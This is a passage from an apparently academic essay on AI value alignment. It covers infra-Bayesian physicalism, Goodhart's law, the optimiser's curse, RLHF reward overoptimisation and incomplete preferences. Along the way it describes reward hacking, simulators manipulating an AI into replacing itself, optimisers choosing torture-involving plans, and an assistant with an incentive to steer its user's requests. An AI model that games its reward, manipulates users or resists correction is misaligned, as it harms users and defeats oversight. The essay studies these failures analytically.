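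AXRP gives one way this could happen. A physicalist hypothesis refers to the agent's own program, so the agent must be able to describe that program. AIXI can't, because no finite program computes what it does, and a hypothesis that included an infinitely long program would get no weight. An agent with access to a computer might get around this if the computer could run a short version of its program. Even so, Kosoy and Appel argue in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* that a highly intelligent Cartesian agent would start with a low probability for physicalism and need a great deal of data to accept it. An intelligent physicalist agent would likewise start with a low probability for the Cartesian view.

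Learning that physicalism is true needn't change what such an agent values. Its loss function could still assign 6 to death and 10 to torture after the agent learned that it was a program running on a physical brain.

### Believing in a simulator

In a stranger variant of this response, people are Cartesian agents who would correctly come to believe in a simulator or a god if they thought for long enough. The simulator would itself be a physicalist.

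The belief would come from the preference for simple hypotheses, since a Cartesian agent that believes it lives in an ordinary universe needs complicated bridge rules. If somebody in another universe with simple laws runs a simulation of the agent and records its observations somewhere easy to describe, such as the spins of certain electrons, the bridge rules are much shorter. Each bit that a hypothesis saves doubles its prior probability, so saving 100 bits multiplies the prior probability of the simulation by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Ordinary experience can't reduce this advantage as long as both hypotheses predict the same observations.

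Kosoy usually discusses this as a danger for AI. Simulators who convinced an AI that it lived in their simulation could control its predictions. They might make it expect a disaster unless it replaced itself with an AI that served them. By the time the prediction proved false, the original AI would already have replaced itself.

This variant does little more to defend the monotonicity principle than the claim that people are Cartesian already does. People who object to a life of torture don't usually mention a simulator, and a Cartesian loss function allows them to prefer death to torture whether or not they believe in one. The variant mainly shows how much a person's beliefs might differ from those of a physicalist machine.

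### Giving a machine its user's values

A loss function defined on what a person sees, feels and does has no clear meaning for a machine with cameras and network connections. Kosoy and Appel count it as an advantage of IBP that its loss functions refer only to computations and their outputs, so a human's loss function could apply to a machine without translation. PreDCA, the proposal for an AI assistant that infers what its user wants, depends on IBP. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes PreDCA under its newer name, Physicalist Superimitation, as a hypothesized way for an AI to reliably learn its user's values and act on them.

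If people are Cartesian agents, this advantage disappears, because the user and the machine value different kinds of thing. Somebody would have to translate her losses for histories into losses for computations. Kosoy and Appel's formula for a selfish agent is an obvious candidate, since it starts with a loss for each complete life. But the universe stops running her program when she dies, and the formula treats the missing part of her life as having gone as badly as possible. With the losses from the earlier example, the translation gives:

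| What happens to the user | Her own loss | Loss after translation |
|---|---|---|
| Good life | 0 | 0 |
| Painless death now | 6 | 10 |
| Life of torture | 10 | 10 |

She would rather die than be tortured, but an assistant with the translated losses would be indifferent between the two. The translation therefore reintroduces the principle, which was not supposed to apply to her.

Even if the assistant has the right losses and shares its user's values, it might still act on beliefs that she rejects. Robert Aumann proved that two agents who start with the same probabilities can't knowingly disagree, even after learning different things. Cartesian agents have no such guarantee, because each one starts from its own point of view. Kosoy conjectures that something like Aumann's theorem holds for physicalist agents in the same universe. Even if that's true, the result wouldn't cover a Cartesian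 user with a physicalist assistant.

Kosoy proposes building the machine around its user's point of view. She calls such machines transcartesian agents, and in her reply to the critical essay on monotonicity she lists them among the ways to explain or avoid the principle. Each of the machine's hypotheses includes a function τ (tau) that takes a physical history *x* and returns the user's actions and observations in that history. Those actions must match what the user's own program would output. The machine's loss can then be *L*(τ(*x*)), where *L* is the user's own loss function, which need not be monotone. In the example, the machine would assign a loss of 6 to the user's death and 10 to the user's torture, as the user does.

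The drawback is that τ is a bridge rule, so the machine might become convinced that the user lives in a simulation. Kosoy doesn't consider this a failure of alignment, because the user would find the same hypothesis convincing if she thought it through. That would keep the two in agreement, but it wouldn't protect them from simulators who were manipulating them both.

A transcartesian agent also has trouble with suffering that its user never observes. Suppose her loss is 10 if she finds out that strangers are being tortured, and 0 otherwise. The machine can reduce her loss to 0 by stopping the torture or by hiding it, and *L* gives no reason to prefer stopping it. Kosoy allows a hybrid loss that also depends on which computations run, but that part must still obey the monotonicity principle. The hybrid loss could favour the strangers being happy, but it still couldn't count their unseen torture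 as worse than their not existing.

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* suggests that the misalignment might be milder if an AI learned to imitate people instead of being given a loss function. An imitator that predicted a person well would refuse to create a life of torture whenever she would, whether for her own sake or for the sake of strangers. However, imitation depends on prediction, and AXRP warns that simulators could also manipulate a Cartesian system that only makes predictions. The imitator might therefore have to reason about the world as a physicalist, even if the person it copied did not.

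## What happens when an imperfect model of values is maximised?

A machine's model of its user's values is unlikely to be exactly right, whether somebody translates the values for it, it infers them from her behaviour or it learns to predict them. Maximising a slightly wrong model sometimes works well and sometimes leaves her worse off than a random choice would. The result depends on both the size of the error and which options it affects. An error does most harm when the model is most wrong about the options it scores highest.

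### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that any statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody relies on it for control. The better-known wording, about measures that become targets, comes from Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on audits of British universities.

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four ways in which a proxy can fail, which both *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise:

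| Kind | Why the proxy fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | It correlates imperfectly with the goal | A coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets tall players, but not the best ones |
| Extremal | The correlation breaks down at extreme values | A medicine that works better at each higher dose in a trial may be poisonous at ten times the highest dose |
| Causal | Raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal | Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative |
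| Adversarial | Somebody games it | Applicants learn that a firm searches CVs for certain words, and add those words |

The basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency*, and the example about long answers comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). A proxy subject to extremal Goodhart can pass every ordinary test. *Embedded Agency* says the extremal kind is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because it involves a sharp change in behaviour as a system scales up.

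### Choosing the best of many plans

An agent with the original bridge transform in effect decides by the monotone hull, which is also a proxy. In the earlier example, a tortured life raised the stated loss by 5 but left the hull unchanged, so an agent that compares plans by the hull ignores the tortured life and considers only the plans' other effects.

Suppose it generates *n* plans at random and carries out the one with the greatest benefit, for example the most happiness. A tenth of all plans also create a tortured life. The benefit of these plans is spread evenly between 0 and 1.2, and the benefit of the other plans between 0 and 1.

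One plan in sixty therefore involves torture and has a benefit above 1. If the agent generates at least one such plan, it will choose torture, because no ordinary plan can do as well. If it generates none, all the benefits lie between 0 and 1, and the best plan involves torture with probability 5/59. The overall probability of choosing torture is

1 − (54/59) × (59/60)ⁿ.

The last column below shows the average utility for somebody who counts a tortured life as −5:

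| Plans compared | Chance of choosing torture | Average benefit | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 23% | 0.94 | −0.19 |
| 100 | 83% | 1.10 | −3.05 |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 1.19 | −3.81 |

The more plans the agent compares, the better it does by its own measure. This is an extremal failure because a higher benefit does not indicate torture among plans with a benefit below 1, but every plan with a benefit above 1 involves torture.

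Ignoring torture isn't enough to cause the failure. If both kinds of plan had benefits between 0 and 1, the chance of choosing torture would stay at 10% however many plans the agent compared, and average utility would rise from 0 towards 0.5. If the benefits of torturing plans were at most 0.8, the chance would fall below 2% with ten plans. Kosoy and Appel's argument that a monotonic AI would be only mildly misaligned assumes something like this case, because it treats suffering as taking up room that happiness could use.

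An agent that counts suffering as bad can still make the same mistake. Suppose it counts a tortured life as −0.1 when its user counts it as −5. Its values don't obey the monotonicity principle, but it scores the best plans involving torture at nearly 1.1 and no ordinary plan above 1. If it compares enough plans, it will almost always choose one that involves torture. It would avoid this only if it counted a tortured life as −0.2 or worse. Dropping the monotonicity principle therefore doesn't answer the Goodhart objection.

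### The optimiser's curse

People who choose the option with the highest estimated value tend to be disappointed, even when the estimates are unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider three options that are all worth 0. An analyst estimates the value of each, with a random error that averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates usually has a positive error, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the average shortfall is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

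The curse weakens as the true values move apart. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give these figures for three options:

| Gap between true values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

If every estimate is equally reliable, the option with the highest estimate is still the best guess, and the only mistake is to expect too much from it. Unequal reliability is more dangerous because the highest estimate can then lead us to a worse option. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagines ten boxes of coins, each marked with an estimate of its contents. One is accurately marked 50. The estimates on the other nine could be wrong by nearly 20 coins either way, and the highest is 60. Each of the nine actually holds 45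 coins, so anyone who takes the box marked 60 gets five fewer coins than the box marked 50 holds.

More searching can make this worse. *Visual demonstration of Optimizer's curse* describes a simulation in which some areas are noisier than others. A more powerful optimiser is more likely to pick a point whose score is mostly noise, and a powerful enough one does worse than random sampling. The agent with *n* plans has the same problem, because the plans it misjudges also have the widest range of scores.

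The usual remedy is to combine each estimate with prior expectations, using Bayes' rule. Suppose we expect the true values to average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of 2 then shrinks to 1 if its error has a standard deviation of 1, and to 0.2 if its error has a standard deviation of 3. An option with a noisy estimate therefore has to look much better than one with a reliable estimate to be chosen. The method requires knowing how much the true values vary and how noisy each estimate is, and one commenter on the essay objects that it isn't obvious which prior to use.

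An agent can treat its user's values in a similar way, by spreading probability over several utility functions. In the example, suppose it gives probability *p* to the function that counts a tortured life as −5, and the rest to one that ignores torture. It subtracts 5*p* from the score of each torturing plan. If *p* is above 4%, the penalty is more than 0.2 and the agent avoids torture once it has enough plans to compare. A probability of 1% would be too low to have this effect.

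The remedy also depends on the candidates, since spreading probability over them changes nothing if none of them counts torture as bad. *Embedded Agency* suggests that Bayes' rule can deal with the regressional kind of failure, but in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski (2019) withdrew his similar claim and concluded that Bayes' rule doesn't fully deal with even that kind. A commenter on the latter agrees that the correct utility function must be among the candidates, and says that the set must therefore be massive.

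A large set requires a lot of computation, and the agent still needs a prior over it. *AISC team report* points out that the best actions usually lie far from the cases where designers have much data about the true value. The agent must therefore rely on its prior in the cases where a mistake would matter most.

This remedy does not help an agent that uses the original bridge transform. An average of several loss functions is itself a loss function, and the agent decides by that function's monotone hull. So however much probability the agent gives to the view that torture is bad, it never rates a plan as worse for adding a life of torture.

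### What the model leaves out

An omission can be disastrous even if people's values do obey a monotonicity principle. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by *L* attributes, such as the quality of a website's content or the well-being of its users. Their model has three parts:

- **Utility:** the human's utility *U*(*s*) rises strictly with every attribute of the state *s*.
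- **Resources:** a state is feasible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* also rises strictly with every attribute, and attribute *i* can't fall below a floor *b*ᵢ.
- **Proxy:** a robot changes the world to maximise a function that rises strictly with some of the attributes and doesn't depend on the others.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum value. Otherwise the robot could lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes.

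In their example, the designers of a recommendation system care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best feasible state has 5 of each, for a utility of 20. If no attribute can fall below 0 and the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, the system raises these two to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to 0. Utility is then about 14.1, so the system has made things worse if utility started above that.

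The floor of 0 limits the damage in this case, but the second theorem gives the condition under which there is no such limit. If the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough, maximising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level. This holds exactly when, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact. Roughly, this means a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than that level. Under some further conditions, diminishing returns ensure this. Each extra unit of revenue is worth less and less compared with the resources it uses, but the robot keeps giving up well-being to get it.

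We can apply the theorem to suffering by treating freedom from torture as an attribute. The theorem assumes that *C* rises with every attribute, so preventing torture must use resources that the robot could use for something else. The plans in the earlier example fit this assumption if torturing plans can reach 1.2 because they save the resources needed to prevent torture. If torture itself used up resources, *C* would not rise with freedom from torture and the theorem would not apply.

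The theorem also assumes that more of anything is always better. Suppose a robot divides ten hours of a person's day between entertainment, which its proxy includes, and rest, which the proxy omits. If more entertainment always raises the proxy, the person gets ten hours of entertainment and no rest. If the proxy stops rising at six hours, six hours of entertainment and four of rest score as high as ten hours of entertainment, so the robot has no reason to either eliminate rest or protect it.

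This helps only if the proxy includes the point at which she has had enough. If she stops enjoying entertainment after six hours but the proxy keeps rising, the robot takes away her last four hours of rest and she gains nothing. If extra rest also stops benefiting her at some point, losing only the surplus does her no harm, but losing more than that does.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. In the first, the robot must keep every omitted attribute constant. If the proxy values the other attributes as the human does, any gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. But this requires the robot to protect attributes that the designers never listed, and to leave bad things as they are. Keeping the number of tortured lives constant would prevent the robot from reducing that number as well as from increasing it.

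The second remedy lets the human change the proxy at regular intervals. If the robot might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, the only way she can be sure of avoiding a loss is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot doesn't waste resources. The human can then give it a proxy made up of the attributes where resources currently do the most good, and choose new ones as priorities change. Each step improves the world as long as the robot acts slowly compared with how fast she reacts and doesn't prevent her from changing the proxy. The world may still stop improving before it reaches the best feasible state. Combining the two remedies would reach that state, but only if the conditions for both hold.

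### Rare answers with enormous scores

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. To stop it from exploiting errors in the reward model, developers usually penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives answer *x* with probability *Q*(*x*), and the trained model gives it with probability *P*(*x*), this is

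*D*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log [*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)].

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this penalty can fail if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error above a given size falls more slowly than any exponential function as that size grows. The paper writes the reward as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is an answer's true utility and *X* is the error.

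For example, suppose the original model's answers have an error above *t* with probability 1/*t*² in the heavy-tailed case, and e⁻ᵗ in the light-tailed case. Training makes the model give such answers with probability 10/*t*, which adds at least about 10 to the average reward. The KL divergence is:

| *t* | How often the model gives these answers | Heavy tail | Light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
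| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

If the error has a heavy tail, the model can gain the same reward with almost no penalty by giving ever rarer answers with ever larger errors, while nearly all its other answers stay the same. Kwa and colleagues prove that if utility has a light tail, average reward can then grow without limit while average utility stays no higher than the original model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, where "catastrophic" means only that training did not raise average utility.

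If the error and the utility are independent and have light tails, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty instead raises average utility without limit. Tails matter in the same way under a cruder form of optimisation, which picks at random among answers with a reward above some threshold.

Related work distinguishes useless optimisation from harmful optimisation. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law, and prove that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which occurs. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds a benign case, in which optimising remains useful because the goal has a heavier tail than the discrepancy. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines the three cases without assuming independence.

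The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seem to have light tails. They scored tens of thousands of sampled texts and also searched for texts with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring text they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13, and doing so would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. But they tested only two open-source models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and they warn that future reward models may have heavier tails. Developers could prevent catastrophic Goodhart by capping the reward.

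Such a limit wouldn't help in the example with *n* plans. No plan scores above 1.2, and the error is never more than the 5 that the proxy leaves out, so there is no heavy tail. Choosing among many plans still does worse than choosing one at random, because the error is not independent of utility. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence doesn't seem to hold in practice, and that several intuitive weaker assumptions aren't enough to give their positive result.

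### When to stop

If optimising helps at first and then does harm, designers could stop before the harm begins. Experiments on learned preferences have tried to find out how far optimisation can safely go. In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxies on its judgements. As optimisation moved the language model away from its original behaviour, the gold reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from that behaviour, then declined. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the proxy on fresh feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

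Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the results depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have now proposed one. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the average gain over the original model is at most

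*σ* √(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They also show that an optimised policy can come within a constant factor of this limit.

If *p* = 1, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million allow 5.4. So a thousand times as much data raises the limit by less than 40%. With a thousand comparisons, increasing *K* beyond about 7.6 doesn't raise the limit and risks exploiting errors in the proxy. Designers should therefore let *K* grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

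To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues had a reward model with 70 billion parameters judge up to 300,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on these judgements, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. It also fitted well when the judgements were noisy and with two methods of optimising. This is the most precise evidence so far on how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. But like the 2022 experiments, the study uses a model in place of people, so it can't reveal errors that come from what people fail to report. More comparisons also wouldn't help a reward model that couldn't represent suffering.

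In another recent experiment, optimising the proxy barely improved the true reward, even at the start. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy that rewarded surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. Stopping early would have saved effort, but the true reward had no peak at which to stop. The proxy was deliberately crude, so the result is weaker evidence about reward models that learn from people's choices.

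Early stopping works better in the example with *n* plans, but only for a designer who knows how bad torture is. The best number of plans to compare depends on what a tortured life counts for:

| Utility of a tortured life | Best number of plans | Average utility at that number |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 8 | 0.72 |
| −5 | 3 | 0.12 |
| −100 | None | 0 |

In the last case, even one random plan has an average utility of −9.49, so the agent should do nothing. In the second case, stopping at three plans still leaves a 13% chance of torture. It also gives up much of the possible benefit, since an agent that counted torture correctly could look for an ordinary plan with a benefit close to 1. A designer who knew the value of a tortured life well enough to choose the stopping point could have put that value in the model instead.

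Limiting the agent in other ways involves a similar trade-off. For instance, it could choose at random from the half of all plans with the highest benefit. The chance of torture would be about 12% and the average benefit 0.77, so someone who counts a tortured life as −5 would get an average utility of 0.19. If the agent chose from the top tenth instead, the chance of torture would rise to 24% and average utility would fall to −0.21.

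### How much a safe model has to contain

Designers might hope to avoid these limits by describing their values in enough detail. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calculates how much detail that description would need for a very capable agent. In the paper's model, the agent knows how its environment works and maximises a fixed proxy that depends only on outcomes.

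They compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot that acts at random will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random objective may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Let *r* be roughly what the best such arbitrary objective achieves by the designer's standards, with an allowance for variation, and let *v* be a higher level below which she would call the result a catastrophe. The theorem says that a proxy must contain at least

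(1/*q*) × [*v* log₂(*v*/*r*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *r*))]

bits of information about her values if the agent is to reach *v* on average. Here *q* is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. The number of bits grows as *q* shrinks because the designer can't tell in advance which good outcomes will be achievable, so the proxy has to identify many of them.

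For example, if *v* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.001, the part in brackets is about 4 bits. If *q* is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or about 500 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for a coding agent, specifying a single safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the proxy might need to specify millions or billions of such outcomes.

This result is stronger than the one about omitted attributes because it covers any way of writing or learning a fixed objective. But it assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, which is not true of human values. Someone who learns that one world is bad because it contains torture can infer that many others are bad too. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value, and argue that the requirement would still be very large. Their argument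 assumes that a whole group is as hard to reach as a single outcome in it. If the groups were broad enough for a capable agent to reach at least one of them in almost any environment, 1/*q* would be close to 1.

A second theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. Under a mild condition, however little information is available, some proxy, optimised to some level, does better than acting with no information. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find that level, and limiting optimisation also limits the good an AI can do.

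Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest that the agent keep learning what the designer wants while it acts. It could ask her about outcomes it is unsure of, and she could correct it as she watches it act. They don't prove any theorems about this case, and they leave open when such learning would prevent a catastrophe.

The example with *n* plans gives a rough idea of how often the user would have to refuse. Suppose the agent compares 1,000 plans but must show her each choice before acting on it. About 17 torturing plans will typically rank above the best ordinary one. She has to reject these one by one, unless the agent learns from her first refusal that she objects to torture, in which case one refusal is enough. In either case, she has to be able to tell from the agent's description that a plan involves torture.

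## Do the objections count against utility functions as such?

Neither objection counts against utility functions as such. The monotonicity objection concerns a restriction that some theories add to them, and the Goodhart objection concerns maximising the wrong one. A third objection does apply to utility functions themselves. People sometimes can't rank two options but aren't indifferent between them, and no single utility function can represent that. One reply is that someone with such preferences could end up paying for something she already had.

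### Any complete and transitive ranking will do

Suppose a person has a complete and transitive ranking of finitely many outcomes. We can build a utility function for her by counting:

*u*(*x*) = the number of outcomes *y* such that she likes *x* at least as much as *y*.

If she likes *x* at least as much as *y*, then by transitivity every outcome that counts towards *y*'s number also counts towards *x*'s, so *u*(*x*) ≥ *u*(*y*). If she likes *x* strictly more, then *x* counts towards its own number but not towards *y*'s, so *u*(*x*) > *u*(*y*). Completeness ensures that she has ranked every pair.

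This proof does not require more to be better. Someone might rank a world with only a good life first, then an empty world, then a world with both a good life and a life of torture, and finally a world with only a life of torture. The construction assigns these worlds utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1. A utility function can represent satiation just as easily. Someone who wants exactly three slices of cake could have the utility function −(*x* − 3)² for *x* slices, which gives −9, −4, −1, 0, −1 and −4 for zero to five slices.

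The monotonicity restriction in IBP comes from the original bridge transform and the worst-case rule. It does not come from using a loss function, since Ogren's non-monotonic version also uses one.

The Goodhart objection also doesn't count against utility functions as such, at least for someone whose preferences are complete. If a function matches her preferences exactly, she prefers no feasible outcome to the one that maximises it. A Goodhart failure can therefore occur only if the function doesn't match her preferences. The objection still matters to designers, who don't have an exact function, but it is an objection to maximising an estimate. If her preferences are incomplete, however, there is no exact function to estimate.

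### Preferences that no utility function fits

Circular preferences are the simplest case. Herb, the investor, has preferences among three companies' shares that go in a circle, so a utility function for him would have to give Fiat a number higher than itself.

Expected utility theory excludes some complete and transitive preferences too. Suppose someone would turn down an ice cream if accepting it carried any risk of causing a life of torture. If the ice cream is worth 1 and the torture −1,000,000, maximizing expected utility means accepting once the risk falls below about one in a million. A larger negative number only lowers the threshold. Her preferences violate the continuity axiom. Representing them takes two scores, one for torture and one for everything else, with the second used only to break ties in the first.

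Incomplete preferences are probably more common. *Nudges and Incomplete Preferences* (2022) describes the philosopher Ruth Chang's best-known example, somebody who prefers neither a career in law to one in philosophy nor the reverse. If she were indifferent, a slightly higher salary in law would make her prefer law. But it may leave her as undecided as before. Treating "no preference" as equal utility would then require

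*u*(law) = *u*(philosophy) and *u*(law with a raise) = *u*(philosophy),

although *u*(law with a raise) > *u*(law). No numbers satisfy all three conditions.

This small-improvement argument shows that no utility function fits her, but not that her preferences are incomplete. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives an example with the same pattern. A coffee drinker can't taste the difference that one lump of sugar makes, so he is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three. But he can taste the difference between one and three, and prefers three. His preferences are complete but not transitive. van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, suggest that such patterns are a problem for rational choice only if the preferences are complete. The career chooser's preferences are more plausibly incomplete than the coffee drinker's, because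 she can see the differences between her options but doesn't know how to weigh them.

A set of utility functions can represent her. She prefers one option to another if every function in the set gives it a higher number:

| | Law | Law with a raise | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Second function | 10 | 11 | 5 |

Both functions assign higher utility to the raise, but they rank law and philosophy in opposite orders, so she has no preference between the two. *Why Not Subagents?* describes a similar agent as two subagents, each of which can veto a trade.

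A machine that maximised either function would never choose an outcome when she preferred another available one, because both functions agree with every preference she has. Incompleteness by itself therefore doesn't make Goodhart failures worse. The dangerous functions are those that contradict her preferences, such as one that gives no weight to torture.

### Twenty dollars in a box

Incomplete preferences also cause trouble for dominance. Hare (2010), in *Take the Sugar*, calls preferences like the career chooser's "insensitive to mild sweetening". He devised a puzzle about them that Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, presents with two closed boxes. A fair coin has determined which box holds a voucher for a skiing holiday and which holds one for a beach holiday. The chooser can't rank the holidays, and $20 wouldn't change that. Somebody then adds $20 to the larger box:

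| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger box with $20 | Skiing + $20 | Beach + $20 |
| Larger box without $20 | Skiing | Beach |
| Regular box | Beach | Skiing |

It seems obvious that she should take the larger box. Without the $20, each box offers an even chance of each holiday, so she should be indifferent between them. The $20 improves the larger box however the coin landed. If she prefers the larger box with the $20 to the same box without it, and is indifferent between the two boxes without the $20, she should prefer the larger box with the $20 to the other box.

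But if the coin landed heads, she doesn't prefer skiing with $20 to the beach, and if it landed tails, she doesn't prefer the beach with $20 to skiing. So she knows that, whatever the larger box contains, she doesn't prefer it to what is in the other box. This supports what Doody calls the Never Worse Principle: if one option's outcome is never worse than another's, rationality doesn't require her to prefer the other.

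For complete preferences, the Never Worse Principle follows from the monotonicity axiom for acts. "Not worse" then means "at least as good", and an act that is at least as good in every state must be at least as good overall. With incomplete preferences, an outcome can be not worse than another without being at least as good. Somebody who takes the $20 violates the Never Worse Principle but not the monotonicity axiom, which doesn't apply because neither box is at least as good as the other in either state.

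Philosophers disagree about which idea to give up. Miriam Schoenfield, and separately Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield, have defended principles like Never Worse. One argument for their side is that the chooser may adopt the attitude she knows she would have with full information. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, answer with two bets, one paying a bonus on heads and the other paying the same bonus on tails. She should be indifferent between them before the toss, even though she knows she won't be afterwards.

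They also argue directly that swapping the prizes makes no difference. Suppose someone can't rank an apple and an orange, but finds poison worse than either in every respect. With three equally likely states, consider these gambles:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| Second | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| Third | Orange | Poison | Apple |
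| Fourth | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each gamble differs from the previous one only by a swap of poison with a fruit. She can rank poison against either fruit, so ordinary reasoning about chances applies, and each swap should leave her indifferent. By transitivity, she is indifferent between the first gamble and the fourth. The only difference between those two is that the apple and the orange have changed places, so swapping them can't matter either. The argument assumes that she can ignore states in which two gambles give the same result. People who choose as Allais recommended would reject that assumption.

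This is a good case for taking the larger box, but Doody shows that the same reasoning also supports a less comfortable choice. Suppose the chooser can either pay $2.50 for the larger box and its $20 or roll a die, which gives her the regular box on a 1 and the larger box with its $20 for free on any other number. Rolling has five chances in six of giving her the same holiday as paying and $2.50 more. If she rolls a 1, she gets the other holiday and no money, which she doesn't consider worse. Rolling is therefore never worse than paying and very probably better. But it yields only $16.67 in cash on average, against $17.50 if she pays, and both options give an even chance of each holiday, so someone who looks only at the chances would pay.

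Doody derives the same verdict from dominance, transitivity and a condition that compares outcomes only within the same state. He thinks the most promising ways out are to accept that she must pay or to give up transitivity. The puzzle disappears if her preferences are complete, because she could then say how much worse the other holiday would be.

### Reasons behind the preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader case against utility as a model of human values. It starts with reward functions, which score each moment and add up the scores. Such a function can't express the value of keeping a promise unless the description of each moment includes the promise. Utility functions over whole histories can express it, but they are so flexible that behaviour hardly constrains them. If somebody buys ten apples and then two oranges, her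 purchases fit a function that assigns apples a higher utility than oranges, but they also fit one that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else.

Their second complaint is that human preferences can be incomplete. A person choosing between a democracy where she risks severe poverty and a rich country without political freedom might find no common scale for the two. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments published in 2019 and 2023 as evidence that people have incomplete preferences. A machine that filled the gaps with its own numbers might steer people towards particular careers or forms of society before they had formed a preference.

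They also object that a preference leaves out the reasons for it. People prefer one act to another because it is kinder or more honest, but a utility function records only the resulting preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by separate standards, then weighs these evaluations against each other where she can, and finally chooses.

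This complaint matters most for the Goodhart objection. If a model only records which plans someone has preferred, it may not generalise to a plan unlike any she has seen. Including her reason for rejecting a plan, such as that it involves torture, gives the model a better chance of identifying torture in an unfamiliar form. But the reason could also be an input to a utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this reply incomplete, because using a single function still assumes that she can always weigh her reasons against each other. They also doubt that a concept like helpfulness, which depends on working out what somebody is trying to do, can be reduced to a simple feature of an outcome.

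A defender of utility functions can accept much of this, because a model can be useful without being exact. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that utility functions are useful partly because they are compact. A full list of someone's comparisons would be enormous and wouldn't show what to do in a new situation. They also accept that people are usually willing to trade their values off against each other within a narrow task, so a local utility function can work. Their case is strongest against giving one function to a machine that acts across a person's whole life.

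Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think incomplete preferences could be an advantage for such machines. Suppose an assistant gets 10 points for each easy request it fulfils and 6 for each hard one. If it maximises its total, it has an incentive to talk its user into making easier requests. If it has no preference between histories in which she makes different requests, it can do its best with each request without trying to influence the next. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale, and that a machine with complete preferences might also be made safe.

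### Paying to keep an apple

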